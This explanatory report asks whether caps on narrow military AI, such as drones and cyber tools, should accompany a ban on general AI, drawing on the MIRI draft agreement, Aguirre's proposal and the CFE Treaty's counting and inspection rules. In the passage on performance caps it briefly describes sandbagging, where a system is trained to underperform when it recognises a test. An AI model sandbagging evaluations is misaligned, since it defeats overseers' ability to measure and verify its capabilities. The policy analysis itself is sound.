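# Limits on narrow military AI as a complement to a ban on general AI

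## What are generality limits, military caps and verification?

Most proposed international treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) target systems that are capable across many fields and can act on their own. A generality limit is a treaty rule that prevents the development of such systems, usually by restricting the scale of training, the process that gives a system its abilities. It leaves most military AI legal, because the software that guides a drone can be extremely good at that job without being good at anything else. A military cap would cover some of the remaining AI by setting an agreed ceiling on its use or capability in one named military domain, such as cyber-attack or the choice of targets. No treaty with either kind of rule is in force.

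Two imaginary rival states, A and B, have signed a ban on general AI, and for now both are keeping it. State A has a large aircraft industry and builds drones that fly and find targets with little help from their operators. State B has fewer drones but a very good cyber unit, which uses AI to find weaknesses in the software behind power grids, ports and air defences. Neither programme breaks the ban, but each government still fears that the other could win a war with the AI that the ban permits.

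### Narrow and general AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks, like the familiar chatbots that write essays, fix computer code and answer legal questions. A weapons treaty would be more practical if it used "narrow" slightly more loosely, to mean capable in one domain or a few related ones, because even a simple drone has to navigate, avoid obstacles and recognise what its camera sees.

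The boundary is harder to draw than these examples suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats self-driving cars as narrow, but counts any system that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks as general. Bengio and colleagues also use adaptability as a criterion. They classify models of protein structure as general-purpose because biologists can adapt them to predict how proteins interact or to design new molecules. Their list of general-purpose types also includes robotics and navigation.

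So the status of State A's drone software may depend on how it was trained. If engineers trained it from scratch on aerial footage to recognise vehicles, it is narrow by any definition. But they might instead have fine-tuned a general model, which means training a finished model further on material from one field. The result could behave the same in flight and still have a good deal of general ability.

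### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights based on examples. The longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the model in a shorter stage called post-training, which includes fine-tuning. Running the finished model is called inference. State B's cyber unit might train a model once and then run thousands of copies of it, day and night, against different networks.

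Existing law focuses on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither this threshold nor comparable ones elsewhere cover inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Models often do better with more of it, because they can reason at greater length or attempt the same problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly. These figures do not come from an experiment, but the mechanism is real, and a limit on training alone does not address it.

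### FLOP and H100-equivalents

The operations are floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total performed during training measures the size of the training run. These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

This total is easily confused with the hardware's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

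Chips differ in speed, so a treaty that limits computing power needs a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a faster successor to the A100. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It sets that capacity at 990 trillion operations per second in a standard number format, and applies the term "covered chip cluster" to anything above 16 H100-equivalents. Some arithmetic shows what such a number means. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need about 28 hours. (Real training runs are slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

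*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements, whose limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so the strictest proposal would forbid runs a hundredth of that size. There is a lot of hardware to monitor. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and in October it estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

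Heim and Koessler give several reasons for measuring the computation used to train a model, even though the worry is about what the model can do. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The amount is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer can budget its computation in advance but can evaluate a model only once it exists. For a ban, that difference is close to decisive, since testing can identify a forbidden system only after somebody has built it.

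FLOP is still a rough proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would, although fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in pre-training. They recommended thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A treaty that uses a threshold as its main prohibition would rely on it more heavily than they recommended.

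### Four kinds of cap

Suppose State A and State B also try to limit each other's drones and cyber units. They can choose from four kinds of ceiling.

A quantity cap limits how many of something a state may hold. Two governments could agree, for example, to hold no more than 1,000 autonomous combat aircraft each. Arms control has mostly worked this way, including the CFE Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. Quantity caps are weaker when a weapon's value lies in its software. Metis' *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020) gives the example of twenty unmanned systems. An inspector can easily count them, but can't tell from the outside whether they can fight as a coordinated swarm. A state could therefore stay at 1,000 aircraft and become much stronger overnight through a software update.

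A performance cap limits how well a system may do a task, as measured by a test. State B might promise that its cyber system will find no more than 30% of the flaws in an agreed collection of programs. Bengio and colleagues report a similar measure from a competition, in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Under a cap, State B would want a low score. It could show inspectors an older version, or train the system to do badly when it recognises the test. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and some models already distinguish test settings from real use.

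An input cap limits what goes into building a system. Both states might agree that no military training run will exceed 10^23 FLOP, or that neither will train targeting software on more than a certain amount of battlefield footage. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, propose limiting computation for military AI alone, which would spare civilian research. They hypothesize that the amount of computation indicates danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. Even if the hypothesis is correct, State A would have to know which of State B's training runs were military.

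A functional limit restricts what a system may do. State A's drones might be allowed to attack a radar station on their own, while a human operator would have to choose any target that is a person. Diplomats have spent more than a decade on rules of this type for autonomous weapon systems. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Support has grown for a two-tier approach that would prohibit systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and place limits and requirements on the rest. Of the four, a functional limit most directly addresses what people fear from such weapons. Compliance is very hard to observe from outside, however, because the same drone can follow the rule one day and break it the next.

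### What arms control is for

Schelling (1961), in *The Future of Arms Control*, gave the classic explanation of why two states that expect to fight each other might still agree to such limits: even war is not a zero-sum game, and enemies can share an interest in avoiding some of its outcomes. With Morton Halperin, Schelling named three aims of arms control, which the textbook chapter *Does Arms Control Have a Future?* lists as making war less likely, making preparation for it cheaper, and limiting its scope and violence if it comes. Pursuing these aims may or may not lead to fewer weapons.

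All three aims apply to the two states. If State A believes that State B's cyber unit could blind its radar in the first minutes of a war, it has a reason to strike early in a crisis. A credible cap on attacks against radar networks would weaken that reason. A ceiling on drones would save both states money, and a rule about human targets might spare civilians.

States usually have mixed motives for negotiating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds advantage to disarmament and stability as a purpose of negotiation, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several purposes at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. State A will naturally propose strict caps on cyber-attack and generous ones on aircraft. Some people think arms control is a mistake altogether. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour it, list the main objections: transparency can expose weaknesses to an enemy, an agreement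 can upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace, and no treaty removes the underlying conflict of interests.

### How states check compliance

Verification is the process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. It begins with the agreement's wording, which has to define what is limited. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how the United States and Russia capped deployed nuclear warheads in the Moscow Treaty of 2002 without agreeing on which warheads counted. Each side declared the number it considered right, and the other could not confirm it. State A and State B would likewise have to agree on what makes an aircraft "autonomous" before anyone could count autonomous aircraft.

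Once the terms are defined, each state makes declarations that list what it holds and where. It also sends notifications when it moves or destroys something on the list. Inspectors may then confirm the starting figures in a baseline inspection.

States check these declarations from a distance through what treaties call national technical means, such as photographic satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. They would operate these systems anyway for ordinary intelligence. A treaty adds a promise not to interfere with the other side's systems. The United States and the Soviet Union first made this promise in 1972, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft ban on the most advanced AI, includes a similar one.

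Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts of power but might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times the 16-chip cluster in the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It. Other sources of information narrow this gap but leave much of it. Epoch AI had traced more than three-quarters of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but its search of public sources, which targeted large sites, had located the buildings that house only 15%. State B could use satellites to count the drones on State A's airfields, but not to inspect their code.

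Some things therefore have to be inspected in person. Routine inspections check whether a state's declarations about its declared sites are accurate. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. In a challenge inspection, one party names an undeclared site that it finds suspicious, and inspectors go there at short notice. START, the 1991 forerunner of New START, gave inspectors a related right to visit "suspect sites", which Woolf describes as places where activities limited by the treaty might occur.

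Woolf says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s, American officials asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, for political reasons, but the two standards were much the same in practice. The 1970s question is more useful for State A and State B, and the answer differs between their two programmes. Twenty hidden drones beyond a ceiling of 1,000 would hardly change a war, and building several hundred more would give State B time to respond. But a forbidden cyber model is a file that State B could copy in an afternoon, so State A might not detect the violation in time.

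## What would a ban on general AI leave armed forces free to build?

How much State A and State B could still build depends on the wording of the ban. One detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft targets superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the agreement. None of its fifteen articles specifically limits military uses of AI, but several would affect armed forces, sometimes in ways that seem unintended.

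### Training under the MIRI agreement

Under the agreement, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance, and anything larger is illegal. Post-training on models that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

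These rules apply regardless of a model's purpose. An air force training software to recognise tanks would follow the same rules as a hospital training software to read X-rays. Many narrow military models would probably stay under 10^22 FLOP anyway.

Above 10^22 FLOP, the agreement would require a state to open its training code and data to review. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site, and either could refuse or demand changes. They could not take data away, but the article does not restrict their reasons for refusing. A Chinese inspector could therefore look through the Pentagon's targeting data and then block the training run. This comes close to an input cap on military AI at 10^22 FLOP, though nobody seems to have intended one. Armed forces would probably demand an exemption before their governments signed, and the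 negotiators would then have to define military training.

The agreement also leaves existing models in use. By the MIRI researchers' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. State B could take the best of these, fine-tune it on software flaws within the post-training limit, and run as many copies as its chips allowed. Under a ban of this kind, armies would therefore keep the general AI they had on the day of signing but couldn't get much better systems. A later signing would leave them with more capable models. The MIRI researchers warn that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments will have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures.

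### Research, carve-outs and chips

The agreement restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, but permits and encourages research on specific applications. Its examples are peaceful, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but one of them, "robotics for specific tasks", describes attack drones as well as warehouse robots. A missile designer could freely improve target-recognition software, but designing a more efficient AI chip to run it inside the missile could break the rules.

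The coalition's technical body may also authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities it considers safe, including self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. An army could use this exception to develop driverless supply trucks, but a rival with a veto could block the training. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council for the same exception, so no single rival could have blocked it.

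The rule on chips would cause more trouble. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would count as such a cluster, and the same three servers on a warship presumably would too. The definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together". A networked swarm of 2,000 drones, each with a hundredth of an H100's computing power, would total 20 H100-equivalents, so on a literal reading it would have to stay in a declared, monitored facility.

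The MIRI researchers accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and their draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Those sites would still have to show that they were not training forbidden models. The monitoring has no other purpose, so a data centre that ran thousands of copies of a permitted hacking model ought to pass.

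### Weapons in the MIRI agreement

Armed forces appear in the agreement mainly as its enforcers. As a last resort, a state may sabotage a forbidden project through cyber operations, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The agreement therefore relies on some of the capabilities that military caps would limit.

The lack of a cap follows from how the MIRI researchers rank the dangers. They consider AI that undermines deterrence and rewards a first strike a serious risk, but one that humanity could probably survive, whereas they think superintelligence would plausibly cause extinction. They also expect a halt to reduce geopolitical instability. It plausibly would reduce the instability caused by surprise breakthroughs in general AI, but it would do little about the instability caused by a rival's better drones.

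An appendix describing a possible route to the full agreement includes one explicit limit on military AI. The MIRI researchers call this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In its first stage, the American and Chinese heads of state jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI. They also adopt a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and the control of nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft, calls the pledge common sense.

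The pledge is a modest functional limit. State B could keep building and testing its cyber tools, and could use them on a power grid if State A had done so first. Air-defence networks are not on the list. The first stage includes some tracking of chips and research, but nothing that would show who was preparing an attack. The fifteen articles do not include the pledge, so the final binding text contains less about military AI than the opening declaration does.

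### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a ban based on what a system can do. He reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (being good at cognitive tasks). The ban would cover building AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three at once. Systems that lack one of the three would stay legal under lighter rules. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and so are most of the weapons that State A is building.

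As a backstop, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model's output, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling for training. He also proposes a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, which is roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. Unlike the MIRI thresholds, the speed limit covers inference directly, but few military systems would reach it.

Below those limits, Aguirre relies on licences and legal liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. This might well restrain a company, but it would hardly restrain State B's air force, which would not submit to a court in State A.

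State B's cyber unit is a harder case than the drones. Breaking into a defended network takes many skills, and a system that has them all may not stay narrow. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

He warns that AGI could fuel an arms race in AI weapons, command systems and cyberweapons, and he counts the exemption of military AI among the flaws of the European Union's AI Act. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes a programme on the scale of Apollo to make AI secure. The American government would fund security features on chips, mathematical proofs that a system has properties such as a working off-switch, and the rewriting of existing software so that it is verifiably secure. If AI does go into weapons and command systems, he wants it to be trustworthy, and he thinks current AI is not.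 But this standard doesn't limit how many weapons armed forces can build, so a fleet of 100,000 reliable drones would meet it.

Two of Aguirre's footnotes come closer to proposing a cap. In one, he suggests forbidding inherently dangerous development, such as AI that replicates and evolves or that is deliberately malicious, which would rule out some cyberweapons. In the other, he recommends stricter treatment for an expert system in virology, even if it is narrow and passive. Military caps rest on the same idea, that some narrow abilities are dangerous enough to need their own rules, but Aguirre does not apply it to weapons.

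### Two separate literatures

Neither the MIRI agreement nor Aguirre's main provisions combine a generality limit with military caps. Fujimoto and Benz would limit computation for military AI alone. Existing law offers no model either. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (opened for signature in 2024), has no provision aimed at the capabilities of general-purpose models.

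Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest to discussing a ban on general AI together with limits on narrow military AI. Finke studies how states might end or relax a limit on training, and mentions military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the risks that signatories might want to reduce. But the limit is a single ceiling on computation. Most of the arguments about combining the two measures therefore have to be pieced together from writers who addressed only one of them.

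### Why a state might insist on caps

Before signing a ban, a government would compare how it would fare in a war with and without one. Suppose State A leads in general AI and State B makes better drones. The ban removes State A's advantage but not State B's, so State A has good reason to refuse unless it gets something in return. Negotiations between the United States and China could look similar. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the MIRI researchers list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. A cap on a weapon in which China is strong would be one way to compensate the United States.

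Aguirre describes the usual objection to any pause in AI, which is that if one side stops, the other will rush ahead. If narrow military AI stays legal, the other side can rush ahead in that area without breaking the ban. The ban may speed this up, because the money and talent now going into general AI would need another use. Aguirre expects AI companies to respond to limits on size by making smaller systems better and more specialised, and armed forces would have the same incentive.

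Something similar happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the MIRI researchers cite as a precedent for numerical limits. The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but it limited only the size of each cruiser, not the number. The signatories then competed by building cruisers up to the permitted size, and the main naval powers had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to limit cruisers as well.

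A state that had already signed could also decide to withdraw. The MIRI agreement allows this on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" have endangered the country's supreme interests. It is unclear whether a rival's drone fleet would qualify, since the treaty's subject is superintelligence. The departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack any project there that aimed at superintelligence. Finke suggests four months' notice instead, mainly so that signatories can respond if an outsider builds a large data centre. Neither proposal would much help a state that is falling behind in permitted weapons.

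A state with inferior drones might prefer to cheat on the ban, because general AI could look like the quickest way to make up for them, especially if the government expects to lose a war otherwise. The best reason for considering limits on narrow military AI together with a ban on general AI is that a state afraid of losing with the weapons it is allowed has a motive to break the ban.

Supporters of a simple ban can reply that leaders who believed in the danger would not refuse to sign because of drones. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Finke likewise assumes that the more governments fear AI, the less they will worry about sovereignty and verification. The 1963 test-ban treaty is an encouraging precedent. It left underground nuclear tests legal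 because they were difficult to detect, and the superpowers kept conducting them for decades without abandoning the treaty.

Neither superpower expected underground testing to let the other win a war, so that precedent applies only if permitted AI is similarly unlikely to decide one. Governments may also differ in how likely they think the danger is. The MIRI researchers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. But a government that accepts the 10% and also thinks its neighbour may well invade will want protection from both. Caps would matter most to such governments, and there could be many of them.

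### Why caps might make a ban harder to reach

Every capped use needs a definition, a way of counting and a system of inspection, and each of these can hold up the talks. The record of controlling technologies that mainly process information is poor. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares them with physical technologies. Binding treaties cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while United Nations work on cyber operations has produced only expert reports, non-binding constraints and confidence-building measures. Automation, which gave armed forces precision-guided weapons and better missile defence, has no international controls. Dumbacher argues that leaders feel little urgency because the harms are intangible and the uses ambiguous, especially if control means giving up a national advantage. Aguirre also doubts that major powers can be prevented from developing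 a technology they strongly want.

Dumbacher's argument is about AGI, so it counts against the ban as well as the caps. But the ban would be easier to verify than most military caps, because large training runs need chips that come from very few factories and that inspectors can count. Targeting software doesn't depend on anything as scarce or as easy to count. Adding caps would tie a very difficult agreement to several that may be even harder.

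States could get round this by negotiating limits on narrow military AI separately from the ban. The MIRI researchers expect different parts of their own plan to end up in different agreements, as they say happened with nuclear arms control. States agreed the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. If talks on drones then collapsed, the ban on general AI would survive. But a state that wanted a cap on drones as a condition of signing the ban would get only a promise of talks, and it took 35 years to get from the IAEA statute to START.

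Caps can also freeze one side's lead. The Washington treaty held Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The unfairness of a cap on military AI might be less visible. For example, a limit on new battlefield footage for training would favor an army that already had recordings from fighting a drone war.

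Negotiators could reduce the lead that caps preserve by setting equal ceilings somewhat above what the weaker side has now, which would give it room to catch up. They could also trade across domains, with State A accepting fewer drones and State B accepting limits on its cyber unit, although there is no agreed way to compare aircraft with hacking software. The ban would also preserve a lead, so anyone who rejects caps for that reason should have doubts about the ban too. Under the MIRI agreement, countries that already have powerful models keep them, while a country that has none may not train its own above 10^24 FLOP.

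The objection about defence is more specific to caps. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the engineers who repair the flaws. Aguirre's plan to rewrite insecure software depends on AI tools that are very good with code. The MIRI researchers expect a period in which AI can attack critical infrastructure before anyone has used AI to secure it, and a performance cap on finding flaws could lengthen that period. The cap could also weaken enforcement of the ban, because cyber sabotage is among the milder kinds of force that the MIRI agreement permits against a forbidden project. Without it, states would have to turn sooner to seizing chips or bombing data centres.

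Supporters of caps can answer that a treaty should limit attacks but not the ability to carry them out, as the No First Use pledge does, with an exception for enforcing the ban. This would protect defensive work but give up most of the verification, because an inspector would see the same model whether State B's cyber unit was using it to repair State B's own power grid or to prepare an attack on State A's.

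## How did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe count and inspect weapons?

Tanks are much easier to inspect than code, but limiting them still took a treaty with eight protocols. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that was then breaking up, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris in November 1990. The treaty capped the number of weapons in five classes, which specialists call treaty-limited equipment. Its main purpose was to remove either side's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe.

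### Ceilings and zones

Each bloc had the same ceilings. The ceilings in the table come from the official British text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The holdings are the states' own declarations, compiled in Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991).

| Class of weapon | Ceiling for each bloc | NATO holdings, November 1990 | Warsaw Pact holdings, November 1990 |
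|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

Some summaries misstate the treaty's ceiling on armoured combat vehicles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) gives it as 36,000 per bloc, but the treaty's article on ceilings gives 30,000, and the preamble gives 60,000 for the two blocs together.

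Because both blocs had the same ceilings, the Warsaw Pact had to give up more than 11,000 tanks and NATO about 4,400. NATO could have added about 1,100 combat aircraft before reaching its ceiling. No single country could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined ceiling, which for tanks meant 13,300.

The ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so they covered the European part of the Soviet Union but nothing in North America. Within that area, the treaty set limits for smaller, nested zones to keep the two armies from massing along their common border. Each bloc could have 7,500 tanks in active units in the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It could have 10,300 in a wider zone that added France, Britain, Italy and the western Soviet military districts. A separate limit of 4,700 covered the northern and southern flanks,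 from Norway and Leningrad to Turkey and the Caucasus. A bloc with the full 20,000 tanks had to keep 3,500 of them in storage sites, each enclosed by a continuous fence with no more than three gates.

### What counted as a tank

A ceiling needs rules for which weapons count towards it, and as how many. Around the start of 1989, the two alliances published substantially different figures for their forces, and Koulik and Kokoski attribute most of the gap to different counting rules. NATO counted artillery with a calibre of 100 millimetres or more, while the Warsaw Pact counted from 75 millimetres, or 50 for mortars. The treaty adopted 100, partly to make inspection easier. "We couldn't go all over the place looking for every 81mm piece," said Colonel William Megill, a Canadian military adviser.

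The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. Negotiators also agreed on lists of existing types, including 24 types of tank, 55 of combat aircraft and about 100 of artillery, and states had to supply photographs. Inspectors could therefore identify a T-72 by sight and didn't have to weigh it. Special rules covered vehicles that looked like troop carriers but could not carry a squad.

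The treaty counted every tank as one, however good it was. It did not limit gun stabilisers or armour, and it allowed states to keep producing new weapons. Stabilisers let a tank fire on the move, which makes it more useful in an attack, but inspectors would have had to look inside each tank to check for them. Koulik and Kokoski considered a limit on armour useless, because an army could add more after every successful inspection. NATO could therefore meet its ceiling and still improve its average tank. It planned to pass more than 2,700 relatively modern tanks from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Italy to allies such as Turkey and Greece, which would scrap older ones instead.

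The treaty did not count some weapons, including museum pieces, weapons used only for research, weapons awaiting export, and armoured vehicles that belonged to internal security forces.

### Declarations and inspections

Every December, each state had to send the others a description of its forces, including the chain of command and the number, type and location of its weapons. Armies normally try hard to hide this information from each other. The descriptions went down to individual regiments and, in some cases, battalions.

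Inspectors then checked a sample. The *Protocol on Inspection*, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), limits their visits based on the number of "objects of verification". An object is roughly one military unit or facility with treaty-limited equipment, such as a regiment, an airfield or a storage depot. A large base may contain several. In February 1991 the Warsaw Pact states declared 1,507 objects and the NATO states 1,899.

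Each state had to accept inspections of 20% of its objects in the first 120 days, so that the others could check its starting figures. The quota fell to 10% a year for the next three years, while states were destroying their surplus. It returned to 20% for another 120 days, to check the results, and then settled at 15% a year. A state could not refuse these inspections, and inspectors could stay at a site for up to 48 hours. Their hosts could keep them out of rooms whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, which are too narrow for a tank.

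To look for weapons hidden outside the declared sites, the protocol allowed challenge inspections of any area of up to 65 square kilometres, for up to 24 hours. Challenge inspections could take up to 15% of a state's quota at first, and up to 23% in the final phase. The host could refuse one, but according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a refused request did not count against the quota.

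The United States rarely used this right. Between July 1992 and March 1996, it led 116 inspections of declared sites and 16 challenge inspections, according to a history of its On-Site Inspection Agency on the FAS website.

### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose a state hides surplus weapons at five of its declared objects, and inspectors visit a random 15% of all its objects in a year. The inspectors have an 85% chance of missing each of the five and about a 44% chance (0.85^5) of missing them all, so they have about a 56% chance of visiting at least one. With ten such objects, that chance rises to 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The chance over two years is also about 80% if the state uses the same five objects in the second year and the inspectors draw a fresh sample.

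These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit one, that the state cannot move the surplus out of their way, and that the whole quota goes to declared objects. If the inspecting states used 23% of the quota for challenge inspections, they would visit about 11.5% of the declared objects, and the chance of reaching one of the five would fall to 46%. No state could use more than half of another's quota, so a country acting alone would have at most a 32% chance. Inspectors making random visits to declared objects would never find weapons in an undeclared warehouse.

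Koulik and Kokoski, who wrote their study at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calculated the odds slightly differently. Their formula for the chance of finding a violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of objects in violation and n is the number of random inspections. If 10% of objects have surplus weapons, 20 inspections have an 88% chance of finding a violation and 40 have a 99% chance. If only 1% do, 100 inspections have a 63% chance and 300 have a 95% chance.

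SIPRI's table looks more reassuring than the 56% above, mainly because it assumes more widespread cheating. Even 1% of the Warsaw Pact's 1,507 objects would be 15 objects. For five objects and a year's quota of 226 inspections, the SIPRI formula gives 53%. (It comes out slightly lower because it allows inspectors to pick the same object twice.)

A 56% chance of detection was probably good enough for tanks, because they are bulky and a few more of them make little difference. Western experts tended to think that a violation would matter militarily only if a side exceeded its limits by 20–30%. For one bloc, 20% would be 4,000 extra tanks. Hiding them in five places would mean putting 800 in each, while the average Warsaw Pact object would have about 13 under the treaty's ceiling, and satellites would very likely detect them. A side that hid only 40 extra tanks in each place might well escape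 detection, but it would gain only 200 tanks.

The best American and Soviet satellites could identify every class of weapon the treaty limited if it stood in the open, so those two countries could send inspectors where something looked wrong instead of choosing sites at random. Most of the other signatories depended on inspections and on whatever their allies chose to share.

### Destroying the surplus

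States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to get down to the ceilings, with at least a quarter of the cuts due within 16 months and 60% within 28. The treaty's rules let states destroy a tank by cutting it up, blowing it up, deforming it or smashing it, and convert a limited number into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines. Other states could send inspectors to watch any number of times, and the host could not refuse. Inspectors recorded serial numbers or put their own marks on the equipment beforehand and checked them afterwards, which made it hard for a state to claim credit for the same weapon twice.

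All this was expensive. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports an estimate of more than 100 million marks for Germany, which had taken over East Germany's arsenal. Belarus stopped destroying weapons in February 1995, saying it lacked the money, and resumed only in October, after Germany had promised help and the first technical assistance had arrived.

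By the deadline in November 1995, states had eliminated 47,424 weapons, 95% of the required total. Wallner adds that 2,351 inspections had turned up few serious problems. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, reports that after 20 years states had eliminated more than 72,000 items and carried out more than 5,500 inspections.

The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. According to the FAS history, the United States withdrew many of its forces because of the Gulf War and its military's post-Cold War reductions, and economic and political upheaval drove much of Russia's reduction. Armies that were shrinking anyway had less reason to cheat, so the low number of serious violations is weaker evidence for the inspection system than it seems. The treaty more clearly succeeded in letting rivals watch each other disarm.

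### How states got round the limits

The largest evasion was legal because it took place before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, when it moved huge amounts of equipment, including about 17,000 tanks, east of the Urals and out of the treaty's reach. The West had expected the Warsaw Pact to destroy about 100,000 weapons, and Koulik and Kokoski report that the move halved that number. In June 1991 the Soviet Union made a promise, which was not legally binding, to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. Russia inherited this promise and had destroyed or converted about a third of the 14,500 by the deadline at the end of 1995. The other states then accepted a new deadline of 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, equipment left outdoors to decay with its hoods open would count as destroyed.

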